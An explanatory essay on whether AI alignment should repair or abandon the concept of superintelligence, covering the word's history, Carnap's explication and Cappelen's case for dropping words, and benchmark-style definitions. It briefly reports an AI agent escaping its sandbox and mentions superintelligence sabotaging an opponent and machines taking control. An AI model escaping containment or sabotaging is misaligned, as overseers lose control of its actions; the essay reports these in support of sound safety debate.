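# Should AI alignment repair or discard the concept of superintelligence?

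## Where the word comes from and what is being asked

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most people who use the word would accept this definition, but it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much more capable the AI must be. For decades these ambiguities hardly mattered, because no machine came close to qualifying under any reading. As of late 2026, AI systems outperform human experts in some fields, and the ambiguities have begun to matter. They matter most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because alignment researchers have long used superintelligence to describe what worries them. They could repair the concept, or they could drop it and describe dangerous systems some other way.

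### From a name for God to a company goal

The word "superintelligence" is older than computers. Nerlich (2024) traces it through the Oxford English Dictionary in *Superintelligence*, a short history on a University of Nottingham blog. The dictionary's earliest example, from 1822, refers to God as "the Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 the word could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it could mean great intellectual power of the sort a clever person might have. The latest example, from 2007, is about film nerds whose superintelligence makes up for their social and physical limitations.

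Meanwhile, writers were imagining superhuman minds. J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is about a child with an enlarged head and an uncanny stare. Its current publisher bills it as one of the first science fiction treatments of superhuman intelligence, according to the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons. In 1930 a London cast performed Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, in which humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that outgrows the desert and eventually does all the world's thinking. The play revolted most critics, as Moynihan recounts in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, but Britton, a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, intended it as a hopeful vision.

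Scientists came to the idea a little later. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) used the term "ultraintelligent" for a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

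Some quotations of Good's sentence leave out its condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good was still an optimist, and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

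It was the philosopher Nick Bostrom who fixed the word "superintelligence" to roughly this idea. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Few people outside futurist circles noticed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) did much better, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as both a dense meditation and a best-seller. When Nerlich searched Google's database of printed books, the word sat near zero until around 2014 and then rose sharply. In newspapers it climbed almost vertically from about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. (The biggest jump in web searches came in 2020 and belongs to a film comedy called *Superintelligence*.)

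OpenAI first used the word to describe a problem and later used it to describe a goal. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a new team to work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) said that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That summer Meta was assembling its own superintelligence team, partly by poaching OpenAI's staff.

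Merriam-Webster gives two senses of *superintelligence*. The main one covers anything that exceeds people in intelligence as a whole "or in some particular measure" of it. The "or" matters because it means a system that exceeds people on only one measure also qualifies.

### Alignment, AGI and a few other terms

OpenAI's 2023 announcement put the alignment problem as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Developers were then aligning models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The concern was that this works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't reliably do when a system is much smarter than they are. The method would therefore fail where the stakes are highest. This argument depends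 on the concept of superintelligence to identify where human supervision stops being reliable, but it doesn't specify how much smarter than humans a system would have to be.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. *AISN 14*, a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains AGI as breadth of performance, while OpenAI chose to speak of superintelligence "to stress a much higher capability level". The meaning of AGI has also shifted since it began as a term in technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). In December 2024 Altman guessed, in remarks that TIME reported, that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. People seem to have attached their grander hopes to superintelligence once AGI seemed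 within reach.

Comparisons between AI and people go wrong mainly because AI abilities are what researchers call jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A satnav works out the fastest route across a continent in about a second, which no taxi driver could do, and will then direct the car into a flooded lane that any driver would see and avoid. Human abilities are uneven too, but people have a fair idea of what else to expect from someone who can plan a route across Europe. With a machine, skill at one task is much weaker evidence of skill at another.

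A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with which capabilities, by which route and against which defences. Someone fitting a window lock, for example, is probably guarding against an opportunist with no tools and little time. In some threat models for AI, the system itself is the intruder, and this is no longer purely imaginary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it.

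An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a copy of a company's network and record how far it gets in breaking in. An evaluation needs a stated task and a way to score it, and the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" provides neither.

### Why the question is pressing now

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics had a stock reply to stories about AI taking over the world. They said there would be warning signs first: AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AIs would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The sceptics saw no reason to worry until then. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that this had happened.

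Two months later, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, and a computer has checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists this first among results from ten days in November. The list also includes near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, and a run of combinatorial conjectures, some of which a 16-year-old solved with an AI pipeline on her laptop.

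The systems behind these results have a strong claim to be superintelligent under the second alternative in Merriam-Webster's definition, because they surpass nearly everyone at a particular and very demanding kind of thinking. They probably do not qualify under the first, because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, as VentureBeat also points out. The same article says in one sentence that the post-human Singularity is not here yet and that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

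Others put superintelligence in the future. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and this to quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Someone who holds that view can admire the Riemann proof and still say that superintelligence has not arrived.

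The definition of superintelligence matters because commitments depend on it. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Several labs may already have built superintelligence if the word is read loosely, but if it is read strictly, a lab could go on training stronger models for a long time before the commitment applied to any of them.

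The proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That can be checked without defining superintelligence, so the proposal does not depend entirely on the word. As Constantin notes, however, the post does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check that labs respect it.

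### The word, the concept and the systems

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate three things that can change independently: the word, the concept it expresses and the systems people apply it to. The concept is the standard people use to decide what counts as superintelligent. The systems are the actual machines, whose abilities don't depend on what anyone calls them.

Nietzsche's English translators changed the word for his figure who surpasses humanity without changing the concept. Alexander Tille called the figure "beyond-man" in 1896, and Thomas Common called it "the Superman" in 1909, as Zinner (2026) describes in *What Does It Mean to Be Super?*. The American order of 2026 that renamed AI "super intelligence" also changed the name without changing the machines. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* calls the new name a distraction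 from the very human problems with AI.

A word can also stay the same while the concept changes, as when "superintelligence" referred first to God, then to clever people and then to computers. Sometimes people make such a change on purpose. In a note to the 1998 paper, Bostrom observed that Moore's law was originally about how many transistors fit on a chip, whereas forecasters cared about how much computing power they could get for the money. The two had risen together but might not always do so. Bostrom suggested restating the law in terms of computing power and keeping the name, which seemed better than coining a new term "for what is basically the same idea".

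The systems can also change while the word and the concept stay the same. Applying a 2014 definition in 2026 may lead to a different verdict because the machines have improved. Aaronson is annoyed by a "shell game" that hides this. A sceptic says that AI will deserve attention once it does some particular thing, AI does it, and the sceptic names another thing, altering the concept to keep the verdict the same. This is not always cheating, provided the sceptic admits that the test has changed. Someone who finds that a machine can prove deep theorems but could not run a corner shop has learned something about how well theorem-proving indicates general ability, and may reasonably want a different test.

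Keeping the three apart helps show what would settle a given dispute. Two researchers who share a definition but disagree about whether a model meets it can run more evaluations. If they agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is a superintelligence, no further test will help, because they differ over the concept. Some people are troubled mainly by the word and its effect on an audience, and a sharper definition might not satisfy them. Nerlich suspects that superintelligence is something people believe in more than something they could recognise, and worries that the word is again coming to suggest something divine. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks technology "prophets" who present God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

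### Five options

One could do five things with the concept, none of which would change the AI systems themselves. The easiest way to see how the five differ is to rewrite an invented pledge, of the kind an AI company might publish, under each.

| Option | Word | Concept | The pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it vague | Same | Same | "We will not train a superintelligence until we can control it." |
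| Sharpen it | Same | One exact version | "We will not train a superintelligence, meaning a system that beats the best human expert at 95% of the tasks on this list, until we can control it." |
| Split it | Same, with qualifiers | Several narrower ones | "We will not train a system with superintelligence in hacking or in persuasion until we can control it." |
| Rename it | New | Same | "We will not train an ultraintelligent machine until we can control it." |
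| Abandon both | None | None | "We will not train a system that can break into a bank's network unaided until we can control it." |

There is a case for leaving the concept vague. People get by with words like "adult" and "dangerous" despite their blurred edges, and a loosely worded pledge covers cases that nobody foresaw. But the company making the pledge also gets to interpret it. A sharper definition removes that freedom, though somebody still has to choose the list, the 95% and the human experts, and a different choice can give a different verdict on the same model.

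Splitting the concept suits people who think jaggedness has broken one idea into several. Bostrom has already split off "speed superintelligence", a system that does what a human mind does, only much faster. Renaming it appeals to people who think the idea is sound but religion, cinema or advertising has spoiled the word. Good's "ultraintelligent" would be a reasonable replacement, since no company seems to want to use it.

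Abandoning both the word and the concept means either naming particular abilities instead or putting nothing in their place. This is close to splitting the concept, because once a pledge lists hacking and persuasion separately, it is unclear what "superintelligence" adds to each item. It may add nothing, or it may express the belief that these abilities will tend to arrive together in one system and that the combination is what people should fear. Whether or not that belief is true, a list of separate abilities would leave it out.

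## How philosophers judge whether a concept should be repaired or dropped

In conceptual engineering, philosophers judge and improve concepts rather than only describe them. They have done this with the concepts of probability, disease, democracy and fish. Fish is a helpful example because few people have a stake in how it is defined. Most of what philosophers have learned from this work applies to superintelligence too.

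### Carnap's explication

Much of the method comes from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who thought people could redesign their concepts much as they redesign their tools. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he called this procedure explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better.

An explication starts by clarifying the old concept with clear examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. One can't define the old concept exactly, or there would be no need to replace it. The examples usually narrow the task. *D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, illustrates this step with the logician Alfred Tarski, who wanted to define "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it applies to friends. After this clarification, one proposes a new concept and states the rules for using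 it.

Carnap judged a proposed replacement for a concept by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although "considerable differences are permitted". A concept's exactness is how far its rules settle which cases fall under it. A fruitful concept supports many general statements, such as scientific laws. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the other three.

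Temperature is one of Carnap's examples. The word "warm" sorts things into two groups, but people draw the line in different places. A swimmer coming out of the North Sea will call a pool warm that someone coming out of a sauna calls freezing. With "warmer than", two people can agree on which of two pools is warmer without agreeing that either is warm, but they still can't say by how much. A thermometer shows which is warmer and by how much, even when the pools feel the same to everyone. Carnap cared even more that scientists could now write general laws connecting temperature with other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas.

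A concept can be improved without putting numbers on it, as Carnap's other stock example shows. People used to count whales as fish, which was inconvenient for zoology. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and which *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Whales are warm-blooded, so the new concept excludes them, even though everyone had considered them clear cases of fish.

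*Piscis*, Carnap's example of a replacement for "fish", uses no numbers or formal logic and may be no less vague than "fish", but more follows from it. Someone who knows that an animal is a *piscis* can predict a good deal about its blood, its breathing and its relatives, whereas someone who knows only that it lives in the sea can't say much about its insides. Carnap wrote that greater exactness was the only essential requirement for an explication, but Brun thinks that this example refutes him, and that a new concept need only be no vaguer than the one it replaces. Numbers don't guarantee fruitfulness either, since a measurable concept may support no more laws than the rough one did. For example, a definition of superintelligence that includes a percentage could be exact and still let us predict nothing.

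### Better for what?

Brun insists that one can judge an explication only relative to a purpose. Carnap's *piscis* is better than "fish" for zoology, but fishmongers went on saying "fish", and nobody thought they were making a mistake. Similarly, botanists use a concept of berry that includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, which suits botany well but would be a poor guide for cooking.

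De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, also concludes that explications aren't right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for a task, and that several may be equally satisfactory. This limits the method, because two people with different purposes can both follow it correctly and arrive at different concepts, with no way to show that either is wrong. They can at least state their purposes, which people arguing about definitions often forget to do.

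Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness conflict even when the concept's purpose is fixed. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, point out that a new concept must differ from the old one to be fruitful, because an identical concept would tell nobody anything new. But if it differs too much, it is no longer a version of the old concept. They regard this as a paradox built into the method. An anonymous referee suggested to them that it was only a trade-off, which seems closer to the truth, since zoologists were able to revise the concept of fish to exclude whales while still including herring.

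The losses can accumulate, though, as they did in the history of logic that the same paper recounts. Debaters in ancient Athens argued from examples and analogies as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle's definition of a *syllogismos*, or deductive argument, included only arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity. The formal system he then built covered only arguments with exactly two premises, made of sentences like "All A is B" and "No A is B". Each step made the concept more exact but excluded more of the arguments people used.

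Dutilh Novaes and Reck give an example from the wine trade that suggests how much loss is acceptable. Bordeaux takes years to mature, but merchants sell it young, so buyers want to know what it will be worth later. Traditionally, experts swirled it, sniffed it and gave an opinion. The economist Orley Ashenfelter instead used a formula based on the summer temperature, the rain at harvest time and the rainfall of the previous winter. It predicted later prices with over 90% accuracy, much better than forecasts that relied on the experts' opinions. This isn't strictly an explication, because Ashenfelter wasn't defining a new concept. But buyers don't mind that the formula hardly resembles an expert's judgement, because it predicts what they had been asking the experts to predict.

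On this view, a revised concept needs to serve the same purposes as the old one more than it needs to resemble it. Its continuity with the old concept is the degree to which people can still use it to answer the questions they asked with the old one.

### The charge of changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method of replacing inexact concepts with exact ones. In 1963 he wrote that to replace the concept used to state a philosophical problem "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Suppose a person wonders whether anyone acts freely. A philosopher who offers an exact new concept of freedom, useful for writing laws of psychology, may have done something worthwhile but hasn't answered that person's question.

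Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is muddled, and that they disappear when one states them in better terms. He also saw no reason to treat ordinary language as a fixed part of the human mind, since people could have grown up speaking something else.

Carnap's work on scientific evidence shows the reply at its most convincing. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but in 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel found that some apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that everything confirms everything. For example, finding that the grass is wet helps to confirm the claim "the grass is wet and the moon is made of cheese", since part of the claim has turned out to be true. Whatever confirms a claim also confirms what follows from it, so wet grass confirms that the moon is made of cheese.

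The trouble is that "confirms" has two meanings. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence E. In one sense, E confirms H when it leaves H probable enough:

P(H | E) > t, where t is some chosen threshold.

In the other sense, E confirms H when it makes H more probable than it was before:

P(H | E) > P(H).

Wet grass confirms the combined claim only in the second sense, by raising its probability from almost nothing to slightly more. The rule that whatever confirms a claim also confirms its consequences holds only in the first sense, because anything that follows from a probable claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. The argument therefore changes the meaning of "confirms" partway through. Carnap admitted in a preface to the second edition that he had confused the same two concepts in parts of the first edition.

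Strawson objected that replacing a concept, as Carnap recommended, changes the subject. That complaint would be odd when the problem comes from a muddle in the old concept, as the cheese paradox does. But not every problem comes from a muddle. Brun grants Strawson's point where people want to understand the old concept itself, as when they ask what we ordinarily mean by blame. For other cases, Brun recommends stating in advance which departures from the old concept are acceptable for the new concept's purpose. A botanist who redefines "berry" this way has not changed the subject, at least among botanists.

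The dispute revived when philosophers began to revise concepts for political reasons as well as scientific ones. Sally Haslanger, for example, treats improving concepts as part of social criticism, a project that Dutilh Novaes and Reck find close in spirit to Carnap's. Anyone who gives "family" a fairer meaning is likely to face the objection that they are no longer talking about families. *The Concept of Democracy* (Cappelen 2023) describes three ways philosophers have responded to this challenge. Some say that it needs no answer, others try to explain how a topic can survive a change of meaning, and the rest concede that it can't, so revising a word's meaning always makes people talk past each other.

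Cappelen also offers a way to keep track of a topic after the word for it has disappeared. Doctors once explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, the humours. Nobody now asks which combination of humours causes diarrhoea, but people still ask why they get it and how to cure it. The inquiry has continued because people still ask the questions that led them to talk about humours. Cappelen recognises that this doesn't fully answer Strawson, since it assumes that "sick" still means roughly what it meant to a medieval patient. But it gives a usable test for any replacement, which is to write down what people originally wanted to know and check whether they can still find it out.

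### When one word covers several concepts

A concept can be split in two without anyone having to give up the word. "Confirmation" and "probability" each turned out to express two concepts. In the case of probability, Carnap distinguished the degree to which evidence supports a statement from how often something happens in the long run. A doctor who says that a patient probably has measles may mean the first, and an insurer who says that one house in a thousand burns down each year means the second, but people still use the word "probability" for both.

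Cappelen collects proposals from several sciences to abandon a concept. Many biologists have suggested dropping "life" as a technical term in favour of more useful notions. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky argued in 2009 that doctors should avoid "health" and "disease" in controversial cases, and should instead describe the patient's state and say separately whether it is bad. Edouard Machery has proposed giving up the concept of a concept.

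The anthropologist Aidan Southall made a similar case against "tribe" in 1970. By the most widely accepted account, a tribal society had simple technology and no writing, lived near subsistence, governed itself, and had its own language, culture and religion. Southall observed that states now claimed all the inhabited land on Earth, so no such society could still be politically independent. The remaining features did not go together in actual cases either. A visitor who learned that a people had no writing could not infer that they had their own religion, but calling them a tribe encouraged that inference.

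"Probability" survived its split, while "tribe" looked much worse. One difference is that the two kinds of probability obey the same mathematics, so a theorem about one is usually a theorem about the other. The supposed features of a tribe had no comparable connection. An umbrella term is useful if finding one of the things under it gives people some reason to expect the others, or if the same generalisations hold for all of them. If neither is true, separate words convey the same information with less risk of a false inference.

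### Giving up a word

Cappelen opens the discussion of abandonment with an exchange from one of Oscar Wilde's trials. The opposing barrister kept asking whether Wilde considered a story blasphemous. Wilde called it disgusting and horrible, and finally said, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." People can also abandon a word partly, as when someone talks about karmic energy only in a yoga class.

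Words usually fall out of use because people lose interest in the things they name. Cappelen gives four reasons to drop words that people still care about.

The first is a mismatch between what a word refers to and what its users want to talk about. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, so there was nothing left to say about it. Other mismatches are partial. The philosophers Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack argued that if "race" means a biological population that breeds mostly within itself, then the groups people usually call races don't qualify, while the Amish might. Cappelen suggests showing people what their word covers and asking whether that is what they want to talk about.

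Cappelen's next reason is that a word may cause people to argue, or agree, without noticing that they mean different things by it. Another is that using the word may have bad effects, as with slurs. It can also harm people's reasoning. In *Herman Cappelen, The Concept of Democracy*, a review of Cappelen's book, Brennan (2026) recalls an author who set out to investigate how to do a certain activity democratically and concluded that it required the author's own ideology. By building that ideology into the word "democracy", the author could suggest that everyone who cared about democracy already shared it, and never had to argue for it.

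The last reason is that people can do better with other words. Josh Habgood-Coote makes this case against "fake news". The phrase sounds like a defence of honest journalism, but politicians use it to discredit honest journalists. English already has "lie", "propaganda", "biased" and "unreliable", which describe more exactly what is wrong with a report. Cappelen calls the four reasons together the "Perfect Argument" for abandonment, though he adds that no argument is perfect.

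Substitutes matter because a defective word may still be the only one available for something people need to say. Some words need no substitute. An atheist who stops talking about sin doesn't need another word for offending God, and nobody should want a better way to insult people by race. But when a word has a legitimate use, the case for dropping it depends on how well the alternative serves that use.

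Cappelen's main example is "democracy", which he would replace with descriptions of particular institutions and acts. In 2021 the Chinese government published a document calling China a thriving democracy. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump, whom critics were calling a threat to American democracy, claimed to be the one trying to save it. Cappelen would rather not argue over who is entitled to the word. The organisation Protect Democracy, for example, has listed seven specific concerns about the Republican Party, including that it spreads disinformation and works to corrupt elections. People can investigate each concern and decide what to do about it, and they would have the same reasons to worry even if someone defined "democracy" so that the party was its true defender.

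Scholars have tried to settle on one good definition of "democracy", but some ask for little more than occasional elections, while the Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries on sixty measures, including adult literacy and the share of women in parliament. Cappelen takes repeated, incompatible and unsuccessful repairs as a reason to give up on a word. Anyone can stop using a word without waiting for others to agree, which isn't true of a repair. Dropping the word also lets each camp use a separate word for what it means. But one person's stopping doesn't change how everyone else uses the word, and a government can't ignore "democracy" when it appears in a treaty.

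Critics worry that these arguments would condemn too many concepts. If vagueness and political abuse are enough reason to drop "democracy", they are also enough to drop "justice", "freedom" and "equality". Jessica Pepp, Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken raised this sort of objection against Habgood-Coote's case for dropping "fake news". Cappelen's answer is to judge each word separately, and to ask anyone who calls "justice" indispensable whether they have really looked for something better. That is fair, but it depends mostly on the claim that something better exists, and Cappelen admits that "better" is hard to define. A substitute may serve the same purpose more precisely or serve a different one.

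Another difficulty with dropping a defective word is that using it may be the easiest way to be understood. Cappelen sympathises with Machery's proposal to give up "concept", but uses the word throughout a book that has it in the title. Cappelen explains in a footnote that avoiding it would have made the book less accessible and committed it to unrelated controversial assumptions. This was surely the right decision, and accessibility is a good reason to keep some other defective words too.

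In *Keep using “democracy” in political theory*, Pinder (2025) disputes Cappelen's arguments only as they apply to political theory. The restriction matters because a word might fail in campaign speeches, where candidates can't define their terms, but still work in academic writing, where theorists can. Cappelen complains that theorists define "democracy" in different ways and then forget the differences when they discuss each other's work. If so, defining the word again won't help much. Finding out whether this happens often enough to justify dropping the word would require reading a lot of political theory.

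### Barring the word

In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test, which Cappelen adopts, for whether people who seem to disagree really do. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. That disagreement must be part of the original one and not just about the meaning of some other word. If they find such a sentence, they disagree about more than words, but if none exists, the dispute was wholly verbal.

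One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word and see whether any disagreement remains. If a botanist and a cook are arguing about whether an aubergine is a berry, the botanist can still explain how the fruit forms from the flower, and the cook can still say that it doesn't work as a dessert. Neither denies what the other has said, so the argument ends. Two doctors arguing about whether grief can be a disease might agree on every symptom and still disagree about whether to prescribe anything. Their real disagreement was about treatment, which the word "disease" had obscured. Similarly, two people arguing over whether a model is superintelligent may find that they disagree about whether its developer should release it.

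The test also works on agreements. Cappelen notes that when one person says "Let's do X" and another agrees, they may mean different things by X and so do different things. This is likely to be worse than a pointless argument, because neither has any reason to check. Two companies that both promise never to build something dangerous should try restating the promise without the word "dangerous" to see whether they mean the same thing.

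Chalmers suspects that verbal disputes have affected the debates over free will, knowledge, justice, life and many other philosophical topics, including the question of what a verbal dispute is. Cappelen shares the suspicion but points out that proving it would require evidence of what the participants meant by their words, which is hard to get once they have died. The test is easier to apply to living participants, who can try to restate their claims.

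A verbal dispute alone is not a reason to abandon a word permanently. Carnap's two senses of "confirmation", for example, only needed separate labels. Cappelen thinks the case for abandoning a word becomes very strong when people keep defining it differently and forgetting that they do, and so many old uses are in circulation that the confusion keeps returning.

### A checklist

No formula combines these tests into a decision. Carnap's criteria conflict, and Cappelen denies that any algorithm can choose between repairing a word and abandoning it. The following questions at least clarify the reasons for a choice. They apply to one use of a word at a time, because a word may pass in one setting and fail in another.

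1. What do people need the word for in this setting? They might want to predict something, write a rule or warn somebody.
2. Is it precise enough for that? People who apply it to the cases that matter should usually reach the same answer.
3. Is it fruitful? Knowing that something falls under the word should help people to predict or decide something else.
4. Do the things it groups together occur together, or at least obey the same generalisations?
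5. If someone has revised the concept, can people still use it to answer the questions they started with?
6. Does the disagreement survive when nobody may use the word? Does the agreement?
7. Does the word mislead people, or let someone assume what they ought to argue for?
8. What could people say instead, and what would they lose by saying it?

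## Definitions that compare AI with human performance

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people, so their precision depends on how fully they describe the comparison. A full description covers the tasks, the comparison group (the humans the machine must beat), the margin, and what counts as one system, including the time, money and help it may use. For example, the claim that a coffee machine outperforms human baristas is imprecise without details of which drinks it makes, which baristas it beat, by how much, and whether someone has to steam the milk for it.

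### From "any man" to 100% of humans

Good set strict terms in 1965, for a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Any man" includes the best chess player and the best novelist, so the machine has to beat a different champion at each activity. "All" is probably too strict, because some activities have a ceiling. Two people who play noughts and crosses properly will always draw, and a machine can do no better than draw with them. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, allows for this. A superintelligence there must either beat all humans by a significant margin in a cognitive domain or perform so well that no improvement is possible. (In a real game that it badly wanted to win, Yudkowsky adds, it might sabotage the other player.)

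In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, social skills and general wisdom. Because of the word "practically", an intellect could fail in a few fields, however seriously, and still meet the definition. Bostrom's 2014 book defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This version replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which could mean average humans, and doesn't specify whose interest determines which domains count.

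In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quoted another of Bostrom's definitions, which requires the machine to outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes this is vague. "Many" is a much weaker requirement than "virtually all", so a machine could meet one definition but not the other.

In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) graded AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they do so narrowly or across a wide range of tasks. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans", and a general system at that level is a superintelligence. The percentiles include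 only adults with the relevant skill, so people who can't read don't lower the standard for writing essays.

The percentages make the comparison group clearer, but the top level sets no minimum margin, so a machine that beat the world's best person by one point in a thousand would qualify. A system must also reach the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks and hesitated to say what percentage counts as most. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

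### Putting a number on "far"

Anyone who finds "far" and "greatly" too loose can try to replace them with a formula. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and compares an AI with teams of human experts in each, under the same limits on equipment and price. For each family it calculates

m = (average score of the AI − average score of the experts) / σ.

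Here σ is the standard error of the difference, which is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two scores, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If m is at least some chosen value, such as 2, the AI counts as superhuman in that family. A superintelligence must outperform the experts across all the families and meet other conditions, such as continuing to improve itself.

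The value of m mostly reflects how sure the testers can be that the AI is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages one point more than the experts on a hundred-point scale, and the differences across tasks have a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks, σ is 10/5 = 2 and m is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the same AI passes with the same one-point lead, because σ is 10/20 = 0.5 and m is 2.

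*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman system as one that outperforms a human in at least one game, does worse in none, and whose play expert judges do not rate below average in any. This definition requires no margin over humans in most games, so a machine that beat people only at draughts and drew with them at everything else could qualify. That may be enough for the paper's purpose, which is to prove a theorem about games, but few people worry about such a machine.

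### DeepMind's ten-year contest

In June 2026, a second Google DeepMind team gave fuller definitions in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set a much higher bar for ASI, which must exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The group's performance means the best that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether as a team of the ideal size or by leaving the job to one brilliant person. Without the single-person option, a system could meet the standard for poetry by writing better than a committee, even if the best human poet wrote better still.

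To show how high the standard is, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years. They compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts coordinate well, but have only the technology, textbooks and other products of human culture that were available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert work within a year.

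The team limits the human experts to 2010 technology because human ability grows with tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet can finish in an afternoon work that once took an office a week. If the standard were whatever people can do now, it would rise with every new tool, including AI. People could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no machine could ever count as better than people. The team thinks that experts limited to 2010 technology could not build a superintelligence in ten years.

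For other purposes, it makes more sense to let the human baseline move. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, and gave the example of a self-driving car. To decide whether the car is safe enough, one should compare it with the drivers it would replace, who already have modern safety aids. Similarly, overseers of AI in 2040 might have tools that let them supervise a machine far more capable than any organisation of 2010. A baseline fixed at one date helps track AI's progress, but each year it becomes a less useful measure of how AI compares with the people in charge of it.

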